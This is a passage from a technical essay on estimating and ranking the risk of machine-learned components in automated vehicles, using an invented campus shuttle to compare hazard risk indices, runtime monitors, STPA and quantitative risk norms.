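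Other researchers have looked for guarantees that need fewer assumptions about the network. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) gives a lower bound on a network's robustness at each level of the network's confidence, and the bound holds with high probability. The number of samples required does not depend on the size of the images or the learning algorithm. But the samples must be independent and come from the data distribution, so this method is as exposed to distribution shift as the others. A robust network can also be wrong, because robustness only means that small changes to an input do not change the output.

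TU Wien Informatics' *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to calculate exactly how reliably a network operates within a defined input domain. For the shuttle, the hard part would be defining a domain that contains every pedestrian. A computer can check a domain defined as "every pixel within 2 per cent of this photograph", but not one defined as "any child near a parked van".

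### Estimates that change during operation

The methods so far give one figure before the system enters service. Other methods monitor the inputs during operation and lower the system's confidence when the inputs look unfamiliar. SafeML, a family of such methods, measures the statistical distance between incoming data and the training data.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a simulated platoon, in which a line of automated vehicles follows one driven by a person. A neural network trained on German traffic signs reads the speed limit. For each of an image's three colour channels, the SafeML monitor calculates the Wasserstein distance from the training images, which is roughly the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. It then draws repeated random samples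 to estimate the probability that a distance at least as large would arise by chance. By the paper's formula, the monitor flags the image as unreliable if that probability is 0.01 or less in any channel.

The flag goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The other inputs include the speed limit on the sign, the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and sensor quality. The output is one of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle stops relying on the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. The same speed and gap can therefore lead to different actions, depending on whether the sign looks familiar.

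Arshadizadeh and colleagues present this as a demonstration of what the approach could add to safety, and did not set out to assess its speed in real time. If the test works as intended, its threshold will cause it to flag between 1 and 3 per cent of ordinary images by chance, depending on how closely the three channels agree. A vehicle that braked at every flag would be a nuisance, and perhaps a danger to those behind it.

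More importantly, the network may read an unfamiliar image, such as a muddy sign, correctly and misread a clean sign. A person in a patterned coat hardly changes the colours of a street scene, so the shuttle's monitor might raise no flag even though the detector misses them. A flag means that the old failure probability may no longer apply, but someone must measure how often the network errs on flagged images before replacing it.

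*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a method that monitors the conditions around the vehicle as well as the network's uncertainty. The example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian while moving. A fault tree traces that hazard back to conditions that could cause it, such as rain, fog, poor light and high speed. Sensors measure these conditions during operation, and a Bayesian network uses the measurements to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

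When it rains, such a network would use the shuttle detector's failure probability for rain, which is 11 times the probability for dry weather. The operator might therefore lower the speed limit or suspend the service until the rain stops. Separate probabilities are more useful here than a yearly average of one in 10,000, which is too low for rain and too high for dry weather.

The hard part is filling in the probabilities. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list three bands for rain, five for fog, three for snow, five for surrounding light, two for the vehicle's own lights and three for speed, which makes 1,350 combinations. Testing a limit of one failure in 10,000 would take 30,000 demands for each combination, or about 40 million in total. A Bayesian network reduces the work by treating some conditions as independent of each other, but the engineers then have to justify that independence,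 as Pai had to for his 12 images.

They also propose to refine the operating domain's limits automatically from simulated drives. The published rules show why a person should check the result. For the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour, while another allows speeds above about 57 if there is little rain. It is hard to see why a faster car would be safer, so the rules may reflect gaps in the simulated data.

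### Is reliability the right thing to measure?

Khlaaf argues that because software failures are systematic, measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and unlikely to reveal the design problems that cause harm. She considers hardware safety techniques even less suitable for machine learning, whose behaviour she describes as non-deterministic.

Khlaaf and Pai seem to contradict each other on that last point because they have different systems in mind. Pai's sign detector always gives the same answer to the same image. Khlaaf also writes about general models such as GPT-3, whose output developers often make partly random. Engineers can still define a failure probability for such a model by averaging over its random outputs as well as its inputs. The harder problem is that nobody can state which inputs a general model will receive.

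Her claim that measurement is infeasible is too strong for a narrow component. Engineers can measure whether a sign detector misses one image in ten, and probably whether the shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 on a particular campus. The claim is much more convincing for the rates required in aviation for catastrophic failures, because no feasible set of labelled images could verify rates that low.

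She is more convincing when she says that a failure rate does not show why failures occur. Two detectors might each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, but one misses people of all kinds in odd poses, while the other misses every wheelchair user seen from a certain angle. The second detector has a fault that engineers could find and correct, and its risk falls entirely on wheelchair users. The team has to examine the individual errors to see this difference.

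Khlaaf's other main argument is that focusing on parts misses failures of the whole system. She defines safety as preventing harm, including harm from a system that does exactly what its designers intended. Even if the shuttle's detector found every pedestrian, the shuttle could still hurt people, for example by braking so sharply that standing passengers fall. Ordinary code around the network can also fail. She cites research in which a "Not a Number" error, the result of an invalid calculation, caused uncontrolled acceleration. A failure probability estimated from labelled images would not include such an error.

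Dong and colleagues partly answer this objection. They start with hazards of the whole system and use a fault tree to work out how reliable the learned component must be, so the component's failure probability is only one input to the assessment. The tree would include the braking injuries if the analysts thought of them, but it cannot include an interaction that nobody has foreseen. Khlaaf also counts fault trees among the hardware techniques that do not suit AI, because they were developed assuming that failures are random.

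Khlaaf instead recommends system-level frameworks based on MIL-STD-882E. These still require an estimate of how likely each hazard is, and she calls determining that likelihood for AI systems an open problem. A team that follows her advice would examine more ways the shuttle could cause harm, but it would still need to estimate how likely the detector is to contribute to each one.

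## Where does a hazard risk index fail for a machine-learned component?

The shuttle team coded its failure to brake 1C because a collision can kill and the team guessed that braking fails on one demand in 10,000. If nearly all of those failures come from the pedestrian detector, the C depends on an estimate of how often a neural network fails. Over its life, a shuttle has to brake for about 6,000 pedestrians. In the first design, without the lower speed limit or the radar brake, one braking failure in 400 kills someone. Under the example figures in MIL-STD-882E, the fatal collision is Remote if braking fails on fewer than one demand in 15,000, and Probable if it fails on between one in 1,500 and one in 150.

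### Remote or Probable?

A record of 45,000 demands without a failure would support "Remote" with 95 per cent confidence, but one shuttle would need 75 years to collect it. The team is more likely to count the detector's misses on a set of recorded crossings, and the class then depends on which crossings it recorded.

| Crossings the team counted (invented) | Pedestrians missed | Expected deaths per vehicle life | Level |
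|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 1 in 20,000 | 0.00075 | Remote |
| A year of ordinary service, with rain on one demand in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | Occasional |
| Low winter sun facing the camera | 1 in 1,000 | 0.015 | Probable |

All three rows describe the same detector. An official who sees "Remote" in one log and "Probable" in another cannot tell whether the second shuttle is worse or whether its engineers tested it on harder days.

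The estimated probability of a miss depends as much on how a miss is defined as on the weather. In Pai's example, the taxiing system can miss one image in ten and still detect nearly every sign, provided the misses are independent. An analyst who entered the per-image miss rate of 0.1 into the matrix would classify the mishap as Frequent.

The matrix records only one letter. The hazard log must record at least the hazard, the mitigation measures and the risk acceptance, and the US Air Force also requires written reasons for a level. None of these rules requires the team to state which crossings it sampled, how it weighted them or what it counted as a miss.

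Many teams may not have this evidence. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked 22 practitioners which properties they test, or should test, in machine-learning models. About 19 per cent of the 128 answers concerned prediction accuracy, and about 6 per cent concerned bias. Drift (changes in the data after release) and fairness each came up twice. The sample is small, and people answering an open question list only what comes to mind. Still, a likelihood class based on such tests would mostly reflect average accuracy on one dataset.

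### One cell for everybody on the crossing

An average can hide a large difference between groups of people. Suppose that wheelchair users account for one demand in 200, and that the detector misses one in 100 wheelchair users and one in 20,000 other pedestrians. Overall, it misses one pedestrian in 10,000, as the team guessed. But half of the people it misses are wheelchair users, and a wheelchair user is 200 times as likely to be missed as anyone else.

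The team could give wheelchair users their own row in the log. The shuttle would have to brake for about 30 of them over its life, with 0.00075 expected deaths, so the row would be coded 1D. That is a lower risk than the 1C for pedestrians in general, but only because wheelchair users are few. If everyone the shuttle met were as hard to detect as a wheelchair user, the expected deaths would be 0.15 and the code 1A. The 1A reflects the danger a wheelchair user faces at each crossing, while the 1D reflects the total harm to wheelchair users as a group, which is what MIL-STD-882E's matrix is built to measure.

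Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 30,000 demands would include about 150 wheelchair users and one or two misses among them, too few to stand out. If the team staged 300 crossings with wheelchairs, it would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. Similarly, a crossing in the shadow of a building may be far more dangerous than the average crossing on the route, and the team will find out only if it counts misses there separately.

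### Hazards that nobody listed

Suppose a student carries a wardrobe mirror across the road in front of the shuttle, and the camera picks up only a reflection of empty road. Nobody on the team had thought of mirrors and no training image contained one, so the team never listed the hazard or assigned it a risk code.

Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), draws on psychological research by Kahneman and Tversky to explain why people overlook such gaps. People tend to judge an event impossible or very unlikely when no plausible cause comes easily to mind. This tendency is especially risky with a learned component, because the conditions that cause a network to make errors may look harmless to a person.

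The team can roughly estimate the chance that the next demand will produce a miss from a cause it has not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of demands. If the detector misses three pedestrians in 30,000 demands, each from a different cause, this chance is about three in 30,000. That equals the whole miss rate so far, which suggests that the list of known causes is far from complete. An estimate based on three events is crude, and it does not identify the next cause.

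### A retrained model under an old index

Suppose the team adds images with low sun and retrains the detector. Low sun accounts for one demand in 100, and the miss rate in those conditions falls from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. But the new detector misses one wheelchair user in 50, twice the previous rate. The retraining has added about six times as many misses as it removed. The team would see an improvement in low sun, and the code for the fatal collision would stay at 1C even if somebody recalculated it.

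A programmer who changes one routine in ordinary software can usually find the functions that depend on it. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so it casts doubt on the evidence behind every log entry that relies on the detector. If 40 entries rely on it and the team retrains every month, the team has 480 rating reviews to do each year.

MIL-STD-882E covers this in principle, since it ties event risk to a stated configuration of hardware and software, but practice can differ. For *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Gregorian and Yoo (2021) interviewed 23 specialists who work on risk in and around the US Department of Defense. Some organisations assessed a programme's risk at a single point in time and did not track how it changed. Careful tracking often faded after a required presentation and largely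 stopped once the product had been built.

A rating can also go out of date when the campus changes, even if the model stays the same. Lewis and colleagues therefore include a monitoring component in their description of a system that uses machine learning. This component raises an alert when a measured quantity, such as drift, passes a set threshold. The shuttle team would still have to decide which alerts reopen which entries in the log.

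### Khlaaf's index for AI systems

Khlaaf adapted the hazard risk index to AI by keeping MIL-STD-882E's codes and rewriting its severity categories. The new categories cover harms that a weapons engineer would rarely consider, such as radicalisation.

| Category | Harm to people, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death, permanent total disability or direct harm |
| Critical (2) | Discrimination, manipulation, incitement or radicalisation that may injure people mentally or physically; a serious error that affects many people |
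| Major (3) | Injury, or a serious error that affects a few people |
| Minor (4) | Injury or error without long-term harm |

Severity depends partly on the number of people affected. The same serious error can therefore be rated Critical when it affects a large group and Major when it affects a small one, which again disadvantages wheelchair users.

Khlaaf's larger change is to add five fields to each entry in the hazard log. They describe the operational design domain, a concept she extends from roads and weather to AI systems in general. Assessors go through the categories in turn and consider what could go wrong when the categories interact, even where no risk is apparent at first. The next table shows her entry for a neural network that screens for skin cancer, beside one for the shuttle.

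| Field | Skin-cancer classifier | Shuttle and wheelchair users (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Human health | Transport |
| Users or agents | End user | Person the model observes |
| Vector, the part of the system where the problem arises | Training data | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race | Disability |
| Assets | Data | Data |

The classifier's hazard is that its training data do not properly represent some groups of patients, so it is more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign when the patient is not white. Khlaaf codes this 2B, meaning Critical and Probable. She leaves the columns for mitigations and the index after mitigation empty because the entry is part of a template.

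Both the severity and the probability in the code are open to question. A missed skin cancer can kill, and death is Catastrophic in Khlaaf's own table, so 1B seems at least as defensible, though the risk level would be High either way. The probability level, B, is harder to assess because she gives no error rate or unit of exposure. If the classifier missed one cancer in 20 among these patients, the probability would be 0.05 per cancer, which falls in MIL-STD-882E's Probable band. But a hospital that used it on 1,000 such cancers would expect 50 misses, which would count as Frequent.

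In another example, she rates a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others as Occasional, with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. That range covers both the Occasional and Probable example bands in the standard.

Khlaaf acknowledges this gap, writing that determining the likelihood of a hazard is "beyond the scope of this paper" and will need new techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. But she tells assessors to recalculate the index after each set of mitigations until they have eliminated all undesirable risk. Without a way to determine likelihood, they cannot know how much a mitigation has lowered it.

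The extra fields help assessors find some unlisted hazards. Khlaaf lists 19 protected characteristics, including disability, so an assessor who works through them would at least ask about wheelchair users, but the list would not lead them to consider a mirror.

### The Navy's attempt to define rigour for AI

Engineers who cannot estimate a likelihood can use a level of rigour instead, as they do for other software. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, examined whether this works for the US Navy. They start with a test for "AI Type" functions. A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximations of reality, such as simulated data, and another if they built it from a sample of a larger population. Any function that scores at least one point gets special treatment.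 The shuttle's detector scores at least one, because its training images are a sample of all the street scenes it could encounter.

They found that the first half of the method works the same way for a learned component. Analysts can still rate the severity of a mishap, choose a software control category and read off the criticality index. The difficulty is doing the work that the index requires. At index 1, engineers must analyse the code, which is probably impossible to do in full for a trained network. Miller and Nagy, in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, also conclude that the Navy should give AI functions less autonomy, because reviewing their code is impractical.

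For a catastrophic hazard, that means moving the function to category 3, which removes the need for code analysis but not for design analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what a design analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. Putting a person on board the shuttle to confirm each decision would defeat the purpose of a driverless vehicle.

They also recommend that developers justify using machine learning, and they supply questions about the data, such as where the training data come from, whether an outside party will review them, and whether the developers trained the model for corrupted inputs. For the shuttle, these questions might expose the shortage of wheelchair users in the data, but they do not determine how many images are enough or what miss rate is acceptable.

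Nagy and Sivapragasam tried their method on a fictional project in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one recipient, and handing a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The project was unfinished when they wrote. To keep attention on the method, they used a simple statistical classifier with 17 input attributes as their worked example, so the example does not show how well the questions would work for a large image network. A year later, *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) presented a level of rigour for AI with 14 tasks across five stages.

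### Ranking the controls instead of the odds

Leveson rejects the likelihood estimate itself. She argues that nobody can predict likelihood accurately for a new design, because people usually build a new system precisely because it differs from the old one. Her alternative begins with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding out how a system could cause harm even when no part fails. It has four steps:

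1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shuttle, one loss is a pedestrian's death, and one hazard is heading towards a pedestrian without braking.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. The driving software commands the brakes, and the detector and wheel sensors report back to it.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, such as failing to command the brakes when a person is in the way, or commanding them too late.
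4. Work out scenarios that could cause each one. For example, the detector labels a wheelchair user as a cyclist, and the driving software delays braking because it expects a cyclist to clear the road quickly.

In that last scenario, an analyst who looked only for broken parts might find nothing wrong with the brakes, sensors or driving software.

Leveson's group applied STPA to an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter and compared the results with the official risk assessment. The official analysts had rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, on the basis of backup hardware and rigorous software development. According to Leveson, STPA found realistic and fairly likely scenarios for every failure the official assessment had dismissed as improbable. It also covered conditions like those of a 1994 friendly-fire accident, which the official matrix left out.

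Leveson's other case is a naval vessel with a software-based positioning system. The vessel entered service on the basis of the official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. She writes that the accident sounds like a scenario that STPA had identified and the project had ignored.

These cases are good evidence that official lists can omit important scenarios, but weaker evidence that STPA ranks risks well, because Leveson's own group collected the evidence and she calls it anecdotal. Neither comparison tested a learned component. Leveson (2026) has since argued more broadly, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, that fault trees and similar tools rest on outdated assumptions about what causes accidents.

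Leveson proposed replacing likelihood in the matrix with a ranking of hazards by the strength of the available controls. The best case is a cause that designers can eliminate, and the worst is one that only training and procedures can address. Gregorian and Yoo, whose thesis she supervised, turned this ranking into a score. A measure that makes the cause rarer through design earns 3 points, one that detects the problem and responds earns 2, and training or procedures earn 1. Several measures of the same kind count once. Totals of 0, 1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6 replace Frequent, Probable, Occasional, Remote and Improbable, respectively.

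They cite the Boeing 787's batteries as evidence for the change. Boeing had predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries caught fire within 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right and failures were independent, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

The shuttle example shows that the new score does not measure how well a mitigation works. The shuttle's lower speed limit counts as a design measure and its radar brake as detection with a response, for a total of 5 points. The probability of a fatal collision is then treated as equivalent to Remote, which gives code 1D and a Serious risk. If the university adds a safety talk for new students, the total rises to 6, the code becomes 1E and the risk falls to Medium, so a less senior official could accept it. The radar brake would get the same 2 points whether it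 stopped the shuttle in 182 of 200 track tests or in only 20.

The rule for severity causes another problem. Assessors rate the severity that would remain after each measure, average the ratings and round down. In the thesis's example, three measures rated 4, 3 and 3 reduce the severity from Catastrophic (1) to Marginal (3). Suppose the project adds a guard rail, which prevents accidents but does not make them less severe, and assessors rate it 1. The average drops to 2.75, so the severity becomes Critical (2). Adding a safeguard therefore worsens the rated severity, because the method averages numbers from an ordinal scale.

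Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge that they are using a simple scale until research shows how effective each kind of measure is. They also expect some people to manipulate the scores, so they recommend that different people rate the measures and the severity. They tried the matrix on an imaginary military helicopter, so there is no accident record to check the ranking against.

### From known weaknesses to unknown scenarios

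Another approach is to rate the general weaknesses of neural networks. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, did this for cameras in automated cars. They considered five weaknesses:

- poor performance in situations unlike the training data
- slow or demanding computation
- decisions that engineers cannot explain
- implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air
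- sensitivity to small changes in the input, including deliberate ones

They assessed each weakness in two ways. One assessment used ISO 26262's ratings of severity, exposure and controllability. The other followed ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, and rated how much damage an attacker could do and how feasible the attack would be. Using both is useful because the same weakness can affect both safety and security. For example, a detector that misses a car because of glare might also miss one carrying a sticker designed to fool it.

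Pavlitska and colleagues identify poor generalisation and lack of robustness as key limitations. They acknowledge assigning the ratings by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The assessment covers neural networks as a class, so two detectors with very different miss rates would get the same rating. It includes a hazard for objects missed in "unseen conditions", but engineers cannot count how often a car meets conditions that nobody has described.

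ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses that problem more directly. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed, including those caused by the limits of sensors and learned components. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and change the design or restrict its use where the risk is too high. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long road tests and varied simulations, and look for evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. When they find one, they move it to the known group and deal with it there. The search continues after release through monitoring of vehicles in use.

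If the shuttle encounters a mirror during a road test, the team can add mirrors to its list and retrain the detector. If it encounters none, the team can still put an upper bound on the combined rate of the scenarios it has missed. Under the usual conditions for the zero-failure bound, 30,000 hours without a hazardous event of an unknown kind would set that bound at one per 10,000 hours. The standard therefore includes unknown hazards in the assessment, but bounding their rate takes as long as bounding any other failure rate.

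Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. They consider ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, control data quality, and support their safety claims with evidence. It covers properties such as robustness, generalisation, bias and fairness, and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing.

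The team might set a separate limit on the shuttle's miss rate for wheelchair users and retest it after each retraining. This would address two of the failures that the index hides, but the team would still have to choose the limit and find enough wheelchair users for the test.

### Ranking when no number exists

Pavlitska and colleagues defend their qualitative ratings by saying they wanted to find the areas that most deserve investigation, which does not require a failure rate. Their argument holds for the shuttle. A broken passenger display is at worst a Negligible mishap, while a missed pedestrian can be Catastrophic. In the Air Force's numbering, even an Improbable fatal collision (12) ranks above a Frequent negligible mishap (13). The team can therefore rank the detector above the display without knowing how often either fails.

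The code is also fairly stable for the detector itself. The fatal collision is a High risk at any miss rate above one in 15,000, so two engineers whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 may still agree that it needs urgent work. That agreement is enough to justify spending money on a radar brake or better tests.

The defence weakens when the team must rank hazards of equal severity. Someone could die if the detector misses a person in low sun, a person in rain or a wheelchair user, so the ranking depends on how often each situation occurs and how often the detector then misses the person. A team without those figures could rank the situations by how easily it can test them, and start with the 300 staged wheelchair crossings. It would then use the ranking only to decide what to measure, which the UK Ministry of Defence's advice on matrices allows.

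Some managers told Gregorian and Yoo that they valued the matrix because everyone understands it and it draws senior officials' attention to the highest risks. Other interviewees said that much of the work was a formality that nobody intended to use to reduce risk, and that briefings were designed to "make the boss happy".

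## Can measured rates and ranked judgements be combined?

The shuttle team can rank a missed pedestrian above a broken passenger display without measuring anything, but the ranking does not show whether the shuttle is safe enough to run. To decide that, the team needs a risk acceptance criterion, which is the highest rate of a given harm that somebody will accept. Engineers can set this limit for the whole vehicle, divide it among the hazards, and work out how reliable each part must be. They then use measured rates where tests can supply them and judgement elsewhere.

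### A limit for each kind of harm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, proposed this method for automated vehicles. Warg and colleagues give four reasons why ISO 26262's ratings of hazards in each driving situation do not suit a vehicle that makes its own decisions:

- The number of situations is virtually infinite, so engineers cannot show that their list is complete.
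- The vehicle's decisions affect which situations it meets. A shuttle that slows down beside parked vans rarely needs to brake hard, so its engineers cannot treat the frequency of hard braking as a given.
- A technical weakness is not always a hazard. Weak brakes can surprise a human driver, but an automated vehicle that detects them can slow down and keep a longer distance.
- Engineers fix one frequency for each condition, although snow depends on the season and pedestrians on the place.

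A quantitative risk norm starts with consequences instead. Engineers define a few classes of consequence, such as death or severe injury, and set a maximum frequency for each. They then sort all possible incidents into types and give each type its own limit. For every consequence class j, the contributions of all incident types k must stay below the limit:

Σ f(j, k) < F(j)

Here f(j, k) is how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and F(j) is the highest acceptable frequency of that consequence.

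Suppose the university plans a second route through the city centre, with a faster shuttle and more pedestrians. The next table shows a possible norm, with invented figures for the number of events per 100 million hours of operation.

| Incident type | Incidents allowed | Deaths | Severe injuries | Slight injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle hits a pedestrian | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Shuttle and another vehicle collide | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 40 |
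| Passenger falls during braking | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 |
| Any other incident | 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | | 1.9 | 16 | 555 |
| Limit | | 2 | 20 | 1,000 |

This arrangement removes a fault of the hazard risk index, which is that splitting one hazard into several can make the shuttle look safer. If the team splits "hits a pedestrian" into ten hazards, all ten still share one limit.

The list of incident types is also complete by definition, because every incident belongs in one of the rows. A collision with the student who carries a mirror across the road counts as hitting a pedestrian, even though nobody anticipated the mirror. But the list does not help the team find the causes of incidents, and Warg and colleagues accept that engineers will still have to analyse scenarios and failures when they design the vehicle to meet its limits.

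### From the budget to the detector

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. It drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. For short events, such as a car cutting in, they calculate:

injury rate = rate of the scenario × probability of hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury

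For a continuing situation, such as following a lorry, the first two terms become the share of driving time spent in it and the rate of hazardous behaviour during that time. Engineers who know the acceptable injury rate can solve either formula for the performance the vehicle needs.

For the city shuttle, the table allows one pedestrian death in 100 million hours. Suppose the shuttle meets one conflict an hour, meaning a pedestrian it must brake for, and a pedestrian it misses has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If p is the probability of a miss:

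1 × p × 0.1 = 1 / 100,000,000, so p = 1 / 10,000,000

The shuttle may therefore miss one pedestrian in 10 million conflicts.

The slower campus shuttle has fewer conflicts and its collisions are less deadly, so the same limit would allow it to miss one pedestrian in 50,000. The team guessed that it would miss one in 10,000, which puts the first design at five times the limit. Lowering the speed would bring the shuttle just to the limit, and adding the emergency brake as well would bring it to a tenth of the limit. The hazard risk index gave the last two designs the same code, 1D.

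Werling and colleagues write that once engineers have calculated a hazard's risk, they can accept it, change what the vehicle is meant to do, or set a safety requirement. One acceptable risk is a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead. Even if the car never reacted, the risk of severe injury would be six in 10 billion hours, which is 0.4 per cent of the figure for human drivers in their example. An example of the second option is dropping automatic lane changes if the required failure rate looks unrealistic for the planned sensors.

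The third option applies when another car has stopped partly in the lane. In the example, this happens once in 50 hours, the autonomous car always crashes if it does not react, and one crash in ten is fatal. A limit of one death in a billion hours allows one failure to react in two million encounters.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each estimate accounts for the other factors. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises an earlier model on this point, because a vehicle's exposure to a scenario depends on how it drives. A city shuttle might have fewer conflicts than the team assumed if it drives cautiously, or more if it drives abruptly.

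Engineers can also use this dependence to meet the limit. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) sets limits by impact speed, from one impact below 10 kilometres per hour in 100,000 hours to one impact above 40 kilometres per hour in a billion hours. It assumes that a pedestrian appears in the road once in 1,000 hours on urban roads driven at 50 kilometres per hour. Dividing 1,000 by a billion shows that at most one in a million of these encounters may end in an impact above 40 kilometres per hour. In the related approach of precautionary safety, a vehicle that cannot achieve the required probability at one speed must drive more slowly on that kind of road. Gyllenhammar's *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* outlines a way to check during the drive whether the vehicle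 is meeting its risk limits and to adjust its decisions accordingly.

### Layers that fail together

The team would need 30 million conflicts without a miss to show that the city shuttle misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10 million. It therefore plans three layers of protection. The camera layer and a new radar brake each fail on one conflict in 1,000, a rate the team can test with only 3,000 conflicts. A remote attendant who watches the video fails to stop the shuttle one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together on one conflict in 10 million, which just meets the limit.

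Now suppose that all three layers send their stop commands through the same computer, and that the computer freezing causes 1 per cent of the camera layer's failures. Whenever it freezes, the other two layers fail too. This happens on one conflict in 100,000, so the shuttle exceeds its limit a hundredfold, and a better radar would not prevent these failures.

Some shared causes are less obvious. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, and all the misses happen in heavy rain, which accounts for 1 per cent of conflicts. In that rain, each sensor misses one pedestrian in ten. If they fail independently in the rain, both miss one in 100 there, or one in 10,000 overall. Multiplying the two overall rates would instead give one in a million.

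Werling and colleagues treat this problem at length. Their design has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the car brakes if any two of the three detect an obstacle. In an example with 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework estimates each failure probability as:

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

This gives estimated failure rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002 for the three sensors. If the sensors are independent, at least two of them fail on about one encounter in 90,000. Getting the same estimate by testing the complete system would take roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure, so dividing the system into parts reduces the testing by a factor of about 100. But one in 90,000 is 22 times the limit for the partly blocked lane.

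BMW's engineers reduce shared causes by using different kinds of sensor and training their networks on separate data. They also look for the shared causes that remain. For example, radar and lidar can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background, and rain both makes obstacles harder to see and lengthens the stopping distance. The framework represents such links in a Bayesian network, with separate estimates for each condition.

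To find the important conditions, the engineers plan experiments that vary several factors together. Werling and colleagues illustrate the benefit with simulated measurements of the distance at which a sensor detects a stopped car. The angle of the stopped car seemed not to matter in 100 runs that changed one factor at a time, but 96 runs that tested every combination showed that it did. The first set of runs missed the effect because it varied the angle only at low speed, and in the model behind the data the angle has a large effect at high speed but none at low speed.

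Critics can object that budgets require failure rates too low to verify and that dividing a budget only hides the problem, and the city shuttle supports this objection. If the team reserves half of its budget for shared causes, those causes must account for no more than one in 20,000 of the camera layer's failures. To show this from ordinary driving, the team would need 60,000 camera-layer failures without a joint failure of all three layers, which would take about 60 million conflicts. Testing the complete shuttle directly against the whole limit would take half as many. Dividing the budget therefore saves testing only if the engineers have some other reason to believe that the layers are independent.

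Design can provide part of that reason. The team could give each layer its own computer and its own connection to the brakes, then disable each computer in turn and check that the other layers still stop the shuttle. This would settle the problem of the frozen computer with a few tests, but not the problem of rain or of a cause that nobody has thought of.

He and colleagues suggest meeting a strict limit in stages. Engineers first prove that the remaining risk is below a threshold they can reach, then reduce the risk and lower the threshold. Regulators can check the risk against the threshold at each stage, but the public has to accept a higher risk until the strict limit is met. The university could keep that risk small by starting with few shuttles, low speeds and an attendant on board.

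Monitoring can limit the harm from a wrong assumption. In the BMW framework, a team analyses every emergency stopping manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock and can have the system switched off on particular stretches of road. Werling and colleagues write that monitoring shows the system working within expected norms, but they publish no crash or failure rates. The system also operates under easier conditions than a city shuttle. The simplified version they use as an example does not run in rain or at roadworks, and it can prompt a driver to take over.

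### What the budget leaves to rigour

The BMW framework keeps ISO 26262's ASIL ratings for programming errors, because Werling and colleagues know of no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. It uses probabilities for what they call performance insufficiencies, such as a detector that misses a car in glare. The partly blocked lane, for example, has a numerical limit for missed detections and a rating of ASIL B for the software's development.

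The framework therefore combines measured rates with ranks by using each for different causes of the same mishap. This is practical, but the final risk estimate leaves out programming errors. Werling and colleagues assume from experience that the development process makes these errors rare enough, but they give no figures. Aviation calculations that assign a failure rate only to hardware have the same gap.

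They also explain why they would prefer a different rating table. ISO 26262's table contains a hidden acceptance criterion that is the same for every product and hazard. If a vehicle operates where human drivers rarely crash, that criterion may be too lax for a manufacturer that has promised to do better than those drivers. Engineers also rate each hazard separately, so the level required for each is the same whether a vehicle has ten hazards or 100, although the total risk may be ten times as high with 100.

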